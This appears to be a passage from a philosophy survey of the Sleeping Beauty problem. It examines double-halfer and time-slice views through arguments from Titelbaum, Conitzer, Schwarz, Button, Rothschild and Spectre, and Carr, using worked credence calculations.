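Titelbaum presented another difficulty in *An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers* (2012). The experimenters toss the usual coin on Monday after Beauty goes back to sleep, and they toss a second fair coin on Tuesday, whose outcome affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that today's coin will land Heads?

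That happens if it is Monday and Monday's coin lands Heads, or if it is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin lands Heads. A double halfer's credence in the first case is 1/2, because she gives Monday's coin a 1/2 chance of Heads, and if Beauty is awake and that coin lands Heads, it must be Monday. Her credence that it is Tuesday is 1/4, and Tuesday's coin is fair, so the second case adds 1/8. The total is 5/8. The exact figure assumes that she divides her credence in Tails equally between the two days, but any credence in Tuesday takes the total above 1/2. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

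Lewisian halfers also get 5/8 on waking, but this answer is more awkward for double halfers. As Titelbaum understands them, they reject Lewis's evening answer of 2/3 because they don't think facts about days and wakings could justify departing from the known chance of a fair coin. Yet by answering 5/8, they depart from that chance themselves. Titelbaum adds that the experimenters could let Beauty toss the coin herself, and she would still have to be more than 50% confident of Heads.

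Builes accepts that this is a strong objection to double halfers who want their credences to match the chances. But a time-slicer's main aim is an impersonal theory of belief. Since "today's coin will land Heads" is merely indexical, Builes argues, an odd answer about it should not embarrass a time-slicer much. But Pust points out in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023) that some indexical claims do seem to have chances. If you have lost track of the date and are holding a fair coin, you should still normally give its next toss a 1/2 probability of Heads. Builes also relies on the chance of Monday's coin in the accuracy argument, and so needs a reason to trust that chance but not the chance of today's coin.

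Pust defends double halfers differently, by arguing that the known chances don't settle the matter. Reasoning from today's coin, which is fair, gives 1/2. Reasoning from the experiment as a whole gives a different answer. The experiment has a 1/2 chance of producing exactly one toss on a day when Beauty is awake, and that toss lands Heads. It has a 1/4 chance of producing two such tosses, one Heads and one Tails, and a 1/4 chance of producing none that land Heads. Today's coin is certain to land Heads in the first case, has a 1/2 probability of Heads in the second, and can't land Heads in the third, which gives 5/8 overall. When known chances conflict, the usual advice is to use the one based on the more specific description. Pust argues that neither description is more specific, since one is about a coin within the experiment and the other is about the experiment itself. If so, the chances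 support the thirder's 1/2 no better than the double halfer's 5/8.

Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that the conflict arises only if Beauty should give Monday's coin a 1/2 probability of Heads, which thirders deny. Thirders can also explain why she shouldn't. Because she is awake, she knows that either Monday's coin landed Tails or today is Monday, and learning that either A or B is true normally makes A more likely. For example, Beauty might dream during the experiment, with no idea what day it is, and give 1/4 to each combination of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday. Waking up would rule out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, and the other three would then get 1/3 each.

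Pust has argued elsewhere that nobody can conditionalize on essentially indexical evidence of this kind. Ackermans answers that Beauty need not actually go from dreaming to waking. It is enough to compare what the two bodies of evidence support, which a time-slicer can do without linking credences at different times. Ackermans admits that this argument may not be conclusive, but it gives thirders a reason to set aside the chance of Monday's coin while trusting the chance of today's. Double halfers need a reason to do the reverse, and Pust doesn't provide one.

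### Two coins

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) gives a case that avoids the complication about indexical claims. The experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coins land, and make her forget the Monday waking. She sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins apart and doesn't know what day it is. If she wakes and sees Heads, how confident should she be that the two coins match?

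| How the coins landed | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | sees Heads | sees Heads |
| Heads, Tails | sees Heads | sees Tails |
| Tails, Heads | sees Tails | sees Heads |
| Tails, Tails | sees Tails | sees Tails |

The answer seems to be 1/2. The coins are fair and independent, so seeing one gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. But the uncentred part of her evidence is only that she sees Heads on at least one day. That rules out two Tails and leaves three equally likely possibilities, and the coins match in only one of them. The Halfer Rule therefore gives 1/3, and does so for Tails by the same reasoning. Thirders get 1/2, because two of the four wakings on which she could see Heads belong to the world where both coins landed Heads.

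If someone had told Beauty only that at least one coin landed Heads, 1/3 would be correct. But she has seen today's coin in particular, and the rule discards this part of her evidence because it is indexical.

If the experimenters later tell her that it is Monday, only two possibilities remain, Heads followed by Heads and Heads followed by Tails, and the rule's answer returns to 1/2. The same happens if they tell her that it is Tuesday. So Beauty starts at 1/2 on Sunday, drops to 1/3 whatever she sees, and knows that she will return to 1/2 whichever day they tell her it is.

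Builes's reply to Titelbaum doesn't cover this case. "The coins match" is a non-indexical claim about what the world is like, which is the kind of claim the Halfer Rule governs. Builes doesn't cite Conitzer's paper, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* five years before his own paper appeared there.

Conitzer treats the case mainly as a violation of the Reflection Principle, which says that if you are certain what credence you will have later, you should have it now. Time-slicers can reject this as a general rule, but the problem remains. An assistant in the room who sees the same coin and knows the day would have credence 1/2 that the coins match, on the Halfer Rule as on any other view. Beauty knows this, and knows the assistant has all her evidence about the coins and more. Hedden's time-slicers defer to better-informed people, so they should think that Beauty's credence ought to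 be 1/2 as well. In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre use a related principle against halfers in general.

The case also counts against Builes's accuracy argument. Let m be Beauty's credence that the coins match. If she gives equal weight to the three remaining worlds and averages over the wakings on which she sees Heads, her expected inaccuracy is

⅓(1 − m)² + ⅔m²,

which is lowest at m = 1/3. The total counts the world with two Heads twice, because she sees Heads on both days there. It comes to ⅔(1 − m)² + ⅔m², which is lowest at 1/2. So in this example the average, which Builes recommends to time-slicers, gives the implausible answer and the total gives the sensible one.

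A halfer could look for a different rule. Conitzer considers one that treats Beauty's present waking as a random selection from all her wakings in the actual world. If both coins landed Heads, she was certain to see Heads, but if only one did, the probability was 1/2. Her credence that the coins match is then 1/2, as it should be. But if the experimenters leave her asleep on any day whose coin landed Tails, the new rule gives 1/3, so what she should conclude from seeing Heads depends on whether they would have woken her to see Tails. The thirder's answer is 1/2 either way. Builes would also have to give up his answer to the original problem under the new rule. A randomly selected waking is certain to be on Monday if the coin landed Heads, but the probability is 1/2 if it landed Tails, so on learning that it is Monday Beauty would raise her credence in Heads to 2/3, as Lewis recommends.

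## Does giving up requirements across time favour one half or one third?

Elga and Lewis both assumed that Beauty should become more confident of Heads when she learns that it is Monday, because the news rules out one of her two Tails positions and no Heads position. Builes's third argument is that a time-slicer can reject this assumption. Elga started from a credence in Heads of 1/2 in the evening and worked back to 1/3 in the morning, while Lewis started from 1/2 in the morning and worked forward to 2/3 in the evening. Neither mentioned the possibility of 1/2 at both times, and for several years the debate went on as if there were only two answers.

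Each starting point is a claim about what Beauty should think at a single moment, and only the required rise connects the two moments. If no basic requirement of rationality connects different moments, a time-slicer can keep both starting points, drop the rise, and accept double halving.

### Can a time-slicer recover the rise?

A requirement across time might still follow from requirements that apply at each time separately. Builes considers whether Hedden's replacement for conditionalization would bring back the Elga–Lewis assumption in this way. Under the replacement, Synchronic Conditionalization, your credence in any proposition H should be C(H | E), where C is your prior credence function and E is your total evidence now. If Beauty kept the same priors all day and gained evidence without losing any, her credence in Heads would have to rise.

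Builes replies, following Bostrom, that Beauty loses evidence as well as gaining it. In the morning her evidence includes "I have not been told that it is Monday", and in the evening she loses this and learns the opposite. Titelbaum's formal framework allows for such losses and still raises her credence in Heads, but it depends on a principle that Titelbaum classes as diachronic. Meacham likewise found that thirders and Lewisian halfers both need some principle of continuity over time.

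The rise doesn't follow from Synchronic Conditionalization alone. Suppose Beauty's priors give 1/3 to the position "Heads, Monday morning", and 1/6 each to "Heads, Monday evening", "Tails, Monday morning", "Tails, Monday evening" and "Tails, Tuesday morning". In the morning, three positions fit her evidence, with weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. In the evening, two positions fit, each with weight 1/6, so her credence is 1/2 again. These priors look contrived, because they favour morning over evening on Monday only if the coin landed Heads, but Synchronic Conditionalization permits them.

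So Builes's reply to the objection works. But it gives no reason to start from 1/2 in the morning, and thirders already accept 1/2 in the evening.

### Schwarz's opposite diagnosis

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees that much of the dispute depends on whether there are requirements across time, but thinks someone who gives them up should be a thirder and that the best case for 1/2 depends on keeping them.

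The argument for 1/3 uses only what Beauty knows when she wakes, and it works like Ackermans's example of dreaming, but without the dream. The set-up by itself equally supports the four combinations of coin and day, and being awake rules out Heads and Tuesday, which leaves Heads with 1/3. (In Schwarz's version, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands Heads.)

Schwarz checks this with a second argument. If "it is Monday" were added to Beauty's morning evidence, she would have one possible position in each world and neither world would be excluded, so the evidence would support Heads to degree 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as likely as Tails-and-Monday. Given Tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. All three positions are then equally likely, so the probability of Heads is 1/3. Neither argument uses what Beauty believed on Sunday.

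The argument for 1/2 starts from Beauty's credence of 1/2 in Heads on Sunday. Schwarz asks which overnight change in her beliefs she should expect, on Sunday, to make them most accurate. If only Monday morning counted, she should wake with a credence of 1/2 in Heads and be certain that it is Monday. But if the coin lands Tails, the experimenters reset her mind on Monday night, so she would wake on Tuesday still certain that it is Monday, which would be false. Schwarz therefore counts both Tails wakings, giving each a weight of 1/4 and the Heads waking a weight of 1/2. Beauty's best credences match these weights, so she should wake with a credence of 1/2 in Heads and 3/4 in its being Monday. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, as Lewis held.

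Schwarz defends these weights with the example of Fred, whom a teleporter will recreate on one moon if a coin lands Heads and on two moons if it lands Tails. If each copy had full weight, Fred should wake with a credence of 2/3 in Tails, although he could have predicted everything he would learn. Ackermans objects that Schwarz's defence of Lewis's answers works only for a version of the problem that differs from Elga's and Lewis's. That objection does not affect the evidential argument for 1/3, which is the only part of the diagnosis that a time-slicer can use.

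Present evidence supports 1/3 in the morning and 1/2 in the evening, while requirements that start from Sunday lead to 1/2 and then 2/3. Neither approach leads to Builes's double halving, which combines the halfer's morning answer of 1/2 with the thirder's evening answer of 1/2. Lewis argued for the morning answer on the grounds that Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday and she has learned nothing relevant since. A time-slicer who rejects requirements across time can't use that reason.

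Schwarz thinks that anyone resisting the evidential argument would probably have to deny that ordinary Bayesian reasoning at a single time applies to self-locating propositions. He takes Builes and Meacham to deny this, and sees no good motive for it. Builes's paper, published five years earlier, offers a motive in the accuracy argument for the Halfer Rule and the time-slicer's deflationary attitude to "I". Bostrom's point about lost evidence is less useful here, because Schwarz compares what different bodies of evidence support without asking Beauty to move from one to the other. The case for 1/2 in the morning therefore depends on the accuracy argument, which assumed equal weights for Heads and Tails.

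Schwarz's way of counting may not give 1/3 when the second waking belongs to a duplicate. If Fred's coin lands Heads, nobody exists on the second moon, so there is no fourth combination for his waking to rule out. Schwarz says in a note that Fred's evidence arguably supports 1/2. The same reasoning seems to apply to Duplicating Beauty, and to the extra observers in Eternal Recurrence and Many Brains, who exist only if one hypothesis is true.

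This matters for Builes's second argument because a time-slicer could answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty without becoming certain that history repeats. Nor would the time-slicer have to mention personal identity, since the difference is whether anyone occupies the fourth position, not who it is. But suppose the experimenters would kill Beauty in her sleep on Monday night if the coin landed Heads, instead of letting her sleep through Tuesday. The fourth combination, Heads-and-Tuesday, would disappear, and her credence in Heads on waking should presumably be 1/2 instead of 1/3. It is hard to see why her fate on a day when she would otherwise be unconscious should matter so much. Pust denies that an unconscious Beauty could count Heads-and-Tuesday as a possibility, and Schwarz replies that she could be dreaming.

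### The sure-thing argument

Builes concludes that an objection to double halving can succeed only if all its premises are synchronic. In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre offer an argument that seems to meet this condition. According to their Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle, if you would give a claim probability r on the information that C is true, and also on the information that C is false, you should give it probability r already.

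They apply the principle to an experiment with two fair coin tosses. All the wakings feel the same, and Beauty forgets Monday before any waking on Tuesday.

| First toss | Second toss | Beauty wakes on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | either result | Monday and Tuesday | 1/2 |
| Heads | Heads | Monday only | 1/4 |
| Heads | Tails | Tuesday only | 1/4 |

On waking, a halfer should have a credence of 1/2 that the first toss landed Heads, because the second toss only settles which day she would sleep through. If she learned that it was Monday, she could rule out the last row. The remaining chances are 1/2 and 1/4, so her credence in Heads would be 1/3. If she learned that it was Tuesday, she could rule out the middle row, with the same result. Since her credence would be 1/3 in either case, the principle requires it to be 1/3 before she learns which day it is.

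The sure-thing principle compares Beauty's actual credence on waking with the credences she would have if she knew more. It differs from Reflection, which connects her credence on Sunday with her credence on waking and requires 1/2 in this case. Button, Rothschild and Spectre calculate the two values of 1/3 by updating from Sunday, which a time-slicer might reject. But the Halfer Rule gives the same two values directly from Beauty's priors, because "Beauty is awake on Monday" is an uncentred fact that excludes one of the worlds. The argument therefore doesn't need to update from Sunday, and it passes Builes's test.

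Builes could appeal to Bostrom again and point out that someone who knows the day doesn't have Beauty's exact evidence plus one more fact. But Beauty hasn't been told the day when she wakes, however the coins land, so it is unclear how this could be evidence about the first toss. Alternatively, Builes could reject the principle for centred information. Beauty's credences would still obey the probability axioms at each moment. Under the Halfer Rule, she gives 1/4 to each combination of first toss and day, so her credence in Heads conditional on Monday is 1/2, even though it would be 1/3 if she actually learned that it was Monday. However, she would then stay at 1/2 while knowing that learning the day would support 1/3, whichever day it was. Conitzer's two-coin case has a similar structure, but it counts only against particular rules, whereas the sure-thing argument applies to all halfers.

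Button, Rothschild and Spectre's second argument also concerns a single moment. Beauty is awake on both days, forgets each day overnight, and sees a screen. The experimenters have tossed each of 40,000 numbered coins twice. If a coin's first toss landed Heads, its second toss decides on which of the two days its number appears on the screen. If the first toss landed Tails, the number never appears. On either day, about 10,000 numbers appear and about 30,000 don't. About 10,000 of the missing numbers belong to coins that landed Heads on the first toss. So if the experimenters pick a number at random beforehand and Beauty doesn't see it on the screen, she should be about 1/3 confident that its coin first landed Heads.

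For any one coin, a day without its number corresponds to a waking in the two-toss experiment, and the other 39,999 coins seem irrelevant. A halfer can deny that the cases are alike, and the Halfer Rule does treat them differently, giving 1/2 with one coin and about 1/3 with 40,000. With two coins, it gives 3/7 if neither number appears but 1/3 if only the other coin's number appears. Button, Rothschild and Spectre find this absurd because the coins are independent.

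### What if identity does matter?

Anyone who finds these results unacceptable could agree that time-slicers should be double halfers but reject time-slice rationality. Builes argues that this has problems too, using a case called Sorites Beauty. If the coin lands Tails, an evil neurosurgeon replaces X% of Beauty's body with qualitatively identical parts on Monday night, and the resulting person wakes on Tuesday. If X is 0, this is the original experiment, and if X is 100, the person who wakes on Tuesday is plausibly a duplicate. The goal of minimising her own total inaccuracy implies that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3 if she and the person who wakes on Tuesday are the same person, and 1/2 if they are not. Anyone who accepts this also needs to say what her credence should be when X is between 0 and 100.

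If the right credence depends on whether they really are the same person, Beauty may have no way of following the advice. If it depends on what she believes about identity, she should apparently average the two answers. With X at 50, she might have a credence of 1/2 that they are the same person, and her credence in Heads would be

½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 5/12.

Builes notes that nobody has proposed an answer other than 1/3 or 1/2 for a case with this structure. Beauty could also spend Monday morning reading journal articles on personal identity. If the articles lowered her credence that the two are the same person to 1/4, her credence in Heads would rise to 11/24, but reading metaphysics should not change anyone's opinion about a fair coin. (Builes's preprint has 3/8 instead of 11/24 because it swaps the two weights.)

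Averaging the two answers is not quite what minimising total inaccuracy requires. If Beauty's credence that the two are the same person is q, her expected total inaccuracy is

½(1 − h)² + ½(1 + q)h²,

which is lowest at h = 1/(2 + q). This gives 2/5 when q is 1/2 and 4/9 when q is 1/4. The numbers are different, but metaphysics still affects her view of the coin.

This is a strong objection to the view that identity decides between 1/3 and 1/2. It supports the No Reference intuition, but it doesn't show that requirements across time are mistaken, because those requirements need not refer to identity. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, applies them wherever one belief state develops from another by updating, whether or not the same person survives. He admits that it is hard to say exactly which cases qualify.

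### Discarding evidence

Jennifer Carr's main objection to time-slice rationality is that it permits people to discard evidence. In *Don't Stop Believing* (Carr 2015), a man with a firm view about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against it. He then involuntarily loses all his beliefs about the study and keeps his old view with full confidence. His beliefs at each moment may fit the evidence he has at that moment. Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality, and thinks the irrationality can only lie in how his later beliefs relate to his earlier ones.

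Hedden would probably reply that the man should be less confident while he remembers the study, but that once no trace of it remains, his evidence supports his old view again. Hedden says much the same about forgetting what you had for breakfast. If the man knew that he tended to forget unwelcome studies, that knowledge would be part of his present evidence and should make him less confident. But Carr's example doesn't include such knowledge, so Hedden has to say that nothing is wrong with the man's later belief.

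Carr accepts that people can't help forgetting, but she thinks retaining information is still an ideal, just as philosophers treat believing everything that follows from your beliefs as an ideal even though people can't do it. She also uses a view from the philosophy of mind on which your beliefs are whatever credences best make sense of your behaviour. On this view you are automatically coherent at any one moment, so a person who rejects requirements across time may have no substantial requirements of coherence left.

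Carr and Schwarz both describe minds that are coherent at every instant but not over time. If you asked Carr's agent where she was from, she would answer Orlando, then Paris a minute later, then Guelph. Schwarz imagines a creature made from one-second segments of many different rational people, and doubts that anyone would recognise it as an agent. Hedden discusses a milder case, in which a demon keeps changing your experiences and erasing your memory of the changes. He thinks your beliefs should change each time, and calls the situation "bizarre and unfortunate" but not irrational. That is reasonable for the demon's victim, whose evidence really does change, but less convincing for Carr's agent if her beliefs change at random rather than in response to her experience.

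Schwarz also answers the worry that you may have no access to your past beliefs. He argues that conditionalization governs how your beliefs change, and doesn't require you to look up an old credence function and decide whether to adopt it. Your beliefs can change in the right way whether or not you can later recall what they were. Schwarz points out that minds exist over time, so a requirement on how they change need not depend on anything outside them. This is his reply to Hedden's internalism, which assumes that your perspective consists of your present mental state.

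Several of Schwarz's examples involve making copies of yourself. In one, you find a lump in your neck that could be cancer. You arrange for someone to make a hundred copies of you, alike in every way you can detect, except that each copy's lump is certainly harmless. If you then match your beliefs to your evidence, you should be confident that you are one of the copies and that your lump is harmless. Schwarz considers this plain self-deception. He adds that someone who changed their beliefs this way would accept pairs of bets, one before the copying and one after, that together guaranteed a loss. Hedden replies to arguments from such bets that two prisoners can each act rationally and still both end up worse off, and he thinks the same can happen to two time-slices of one person. That reply doesn't answer the charge of self-deception, which is about the belief itself. A time-slicer would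 have to say that the copying really does change what you should believe about your own position, however bad your reasons for arranging it.

Builes's version of the view does better in another of Schwarz's cases, Fission Gamble. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and Schwarz tosses a coin with a 99% chance of Heads. If it lands Heads, a machine turns Pedro into 99 copies and leaves you as you are. If it lands Tails, the machine turns you into 99 copies and leaves Pedro as he is. Each of the resulting hundred people wakes in an identical-looking room. You wake and notice that you are not a Pedro. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning about your position lowers your credence in Heads from 0.99 to 0.5, because not being a Pedro is 99 times more likely if the coin landed Tails, which exactly cancels the coin's bias. Schwarz thinks your credence should stay at 0.99, since you knew beforehand what you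 would experience. The Halfer Rule gives the same answer as Schwarz without a requirement across time, because someone with your memories was certain to wake in such a room either way. But if the rooms were visibly numbered and you saw that yours was room 17, the rule would also lower your credence to 0.5.
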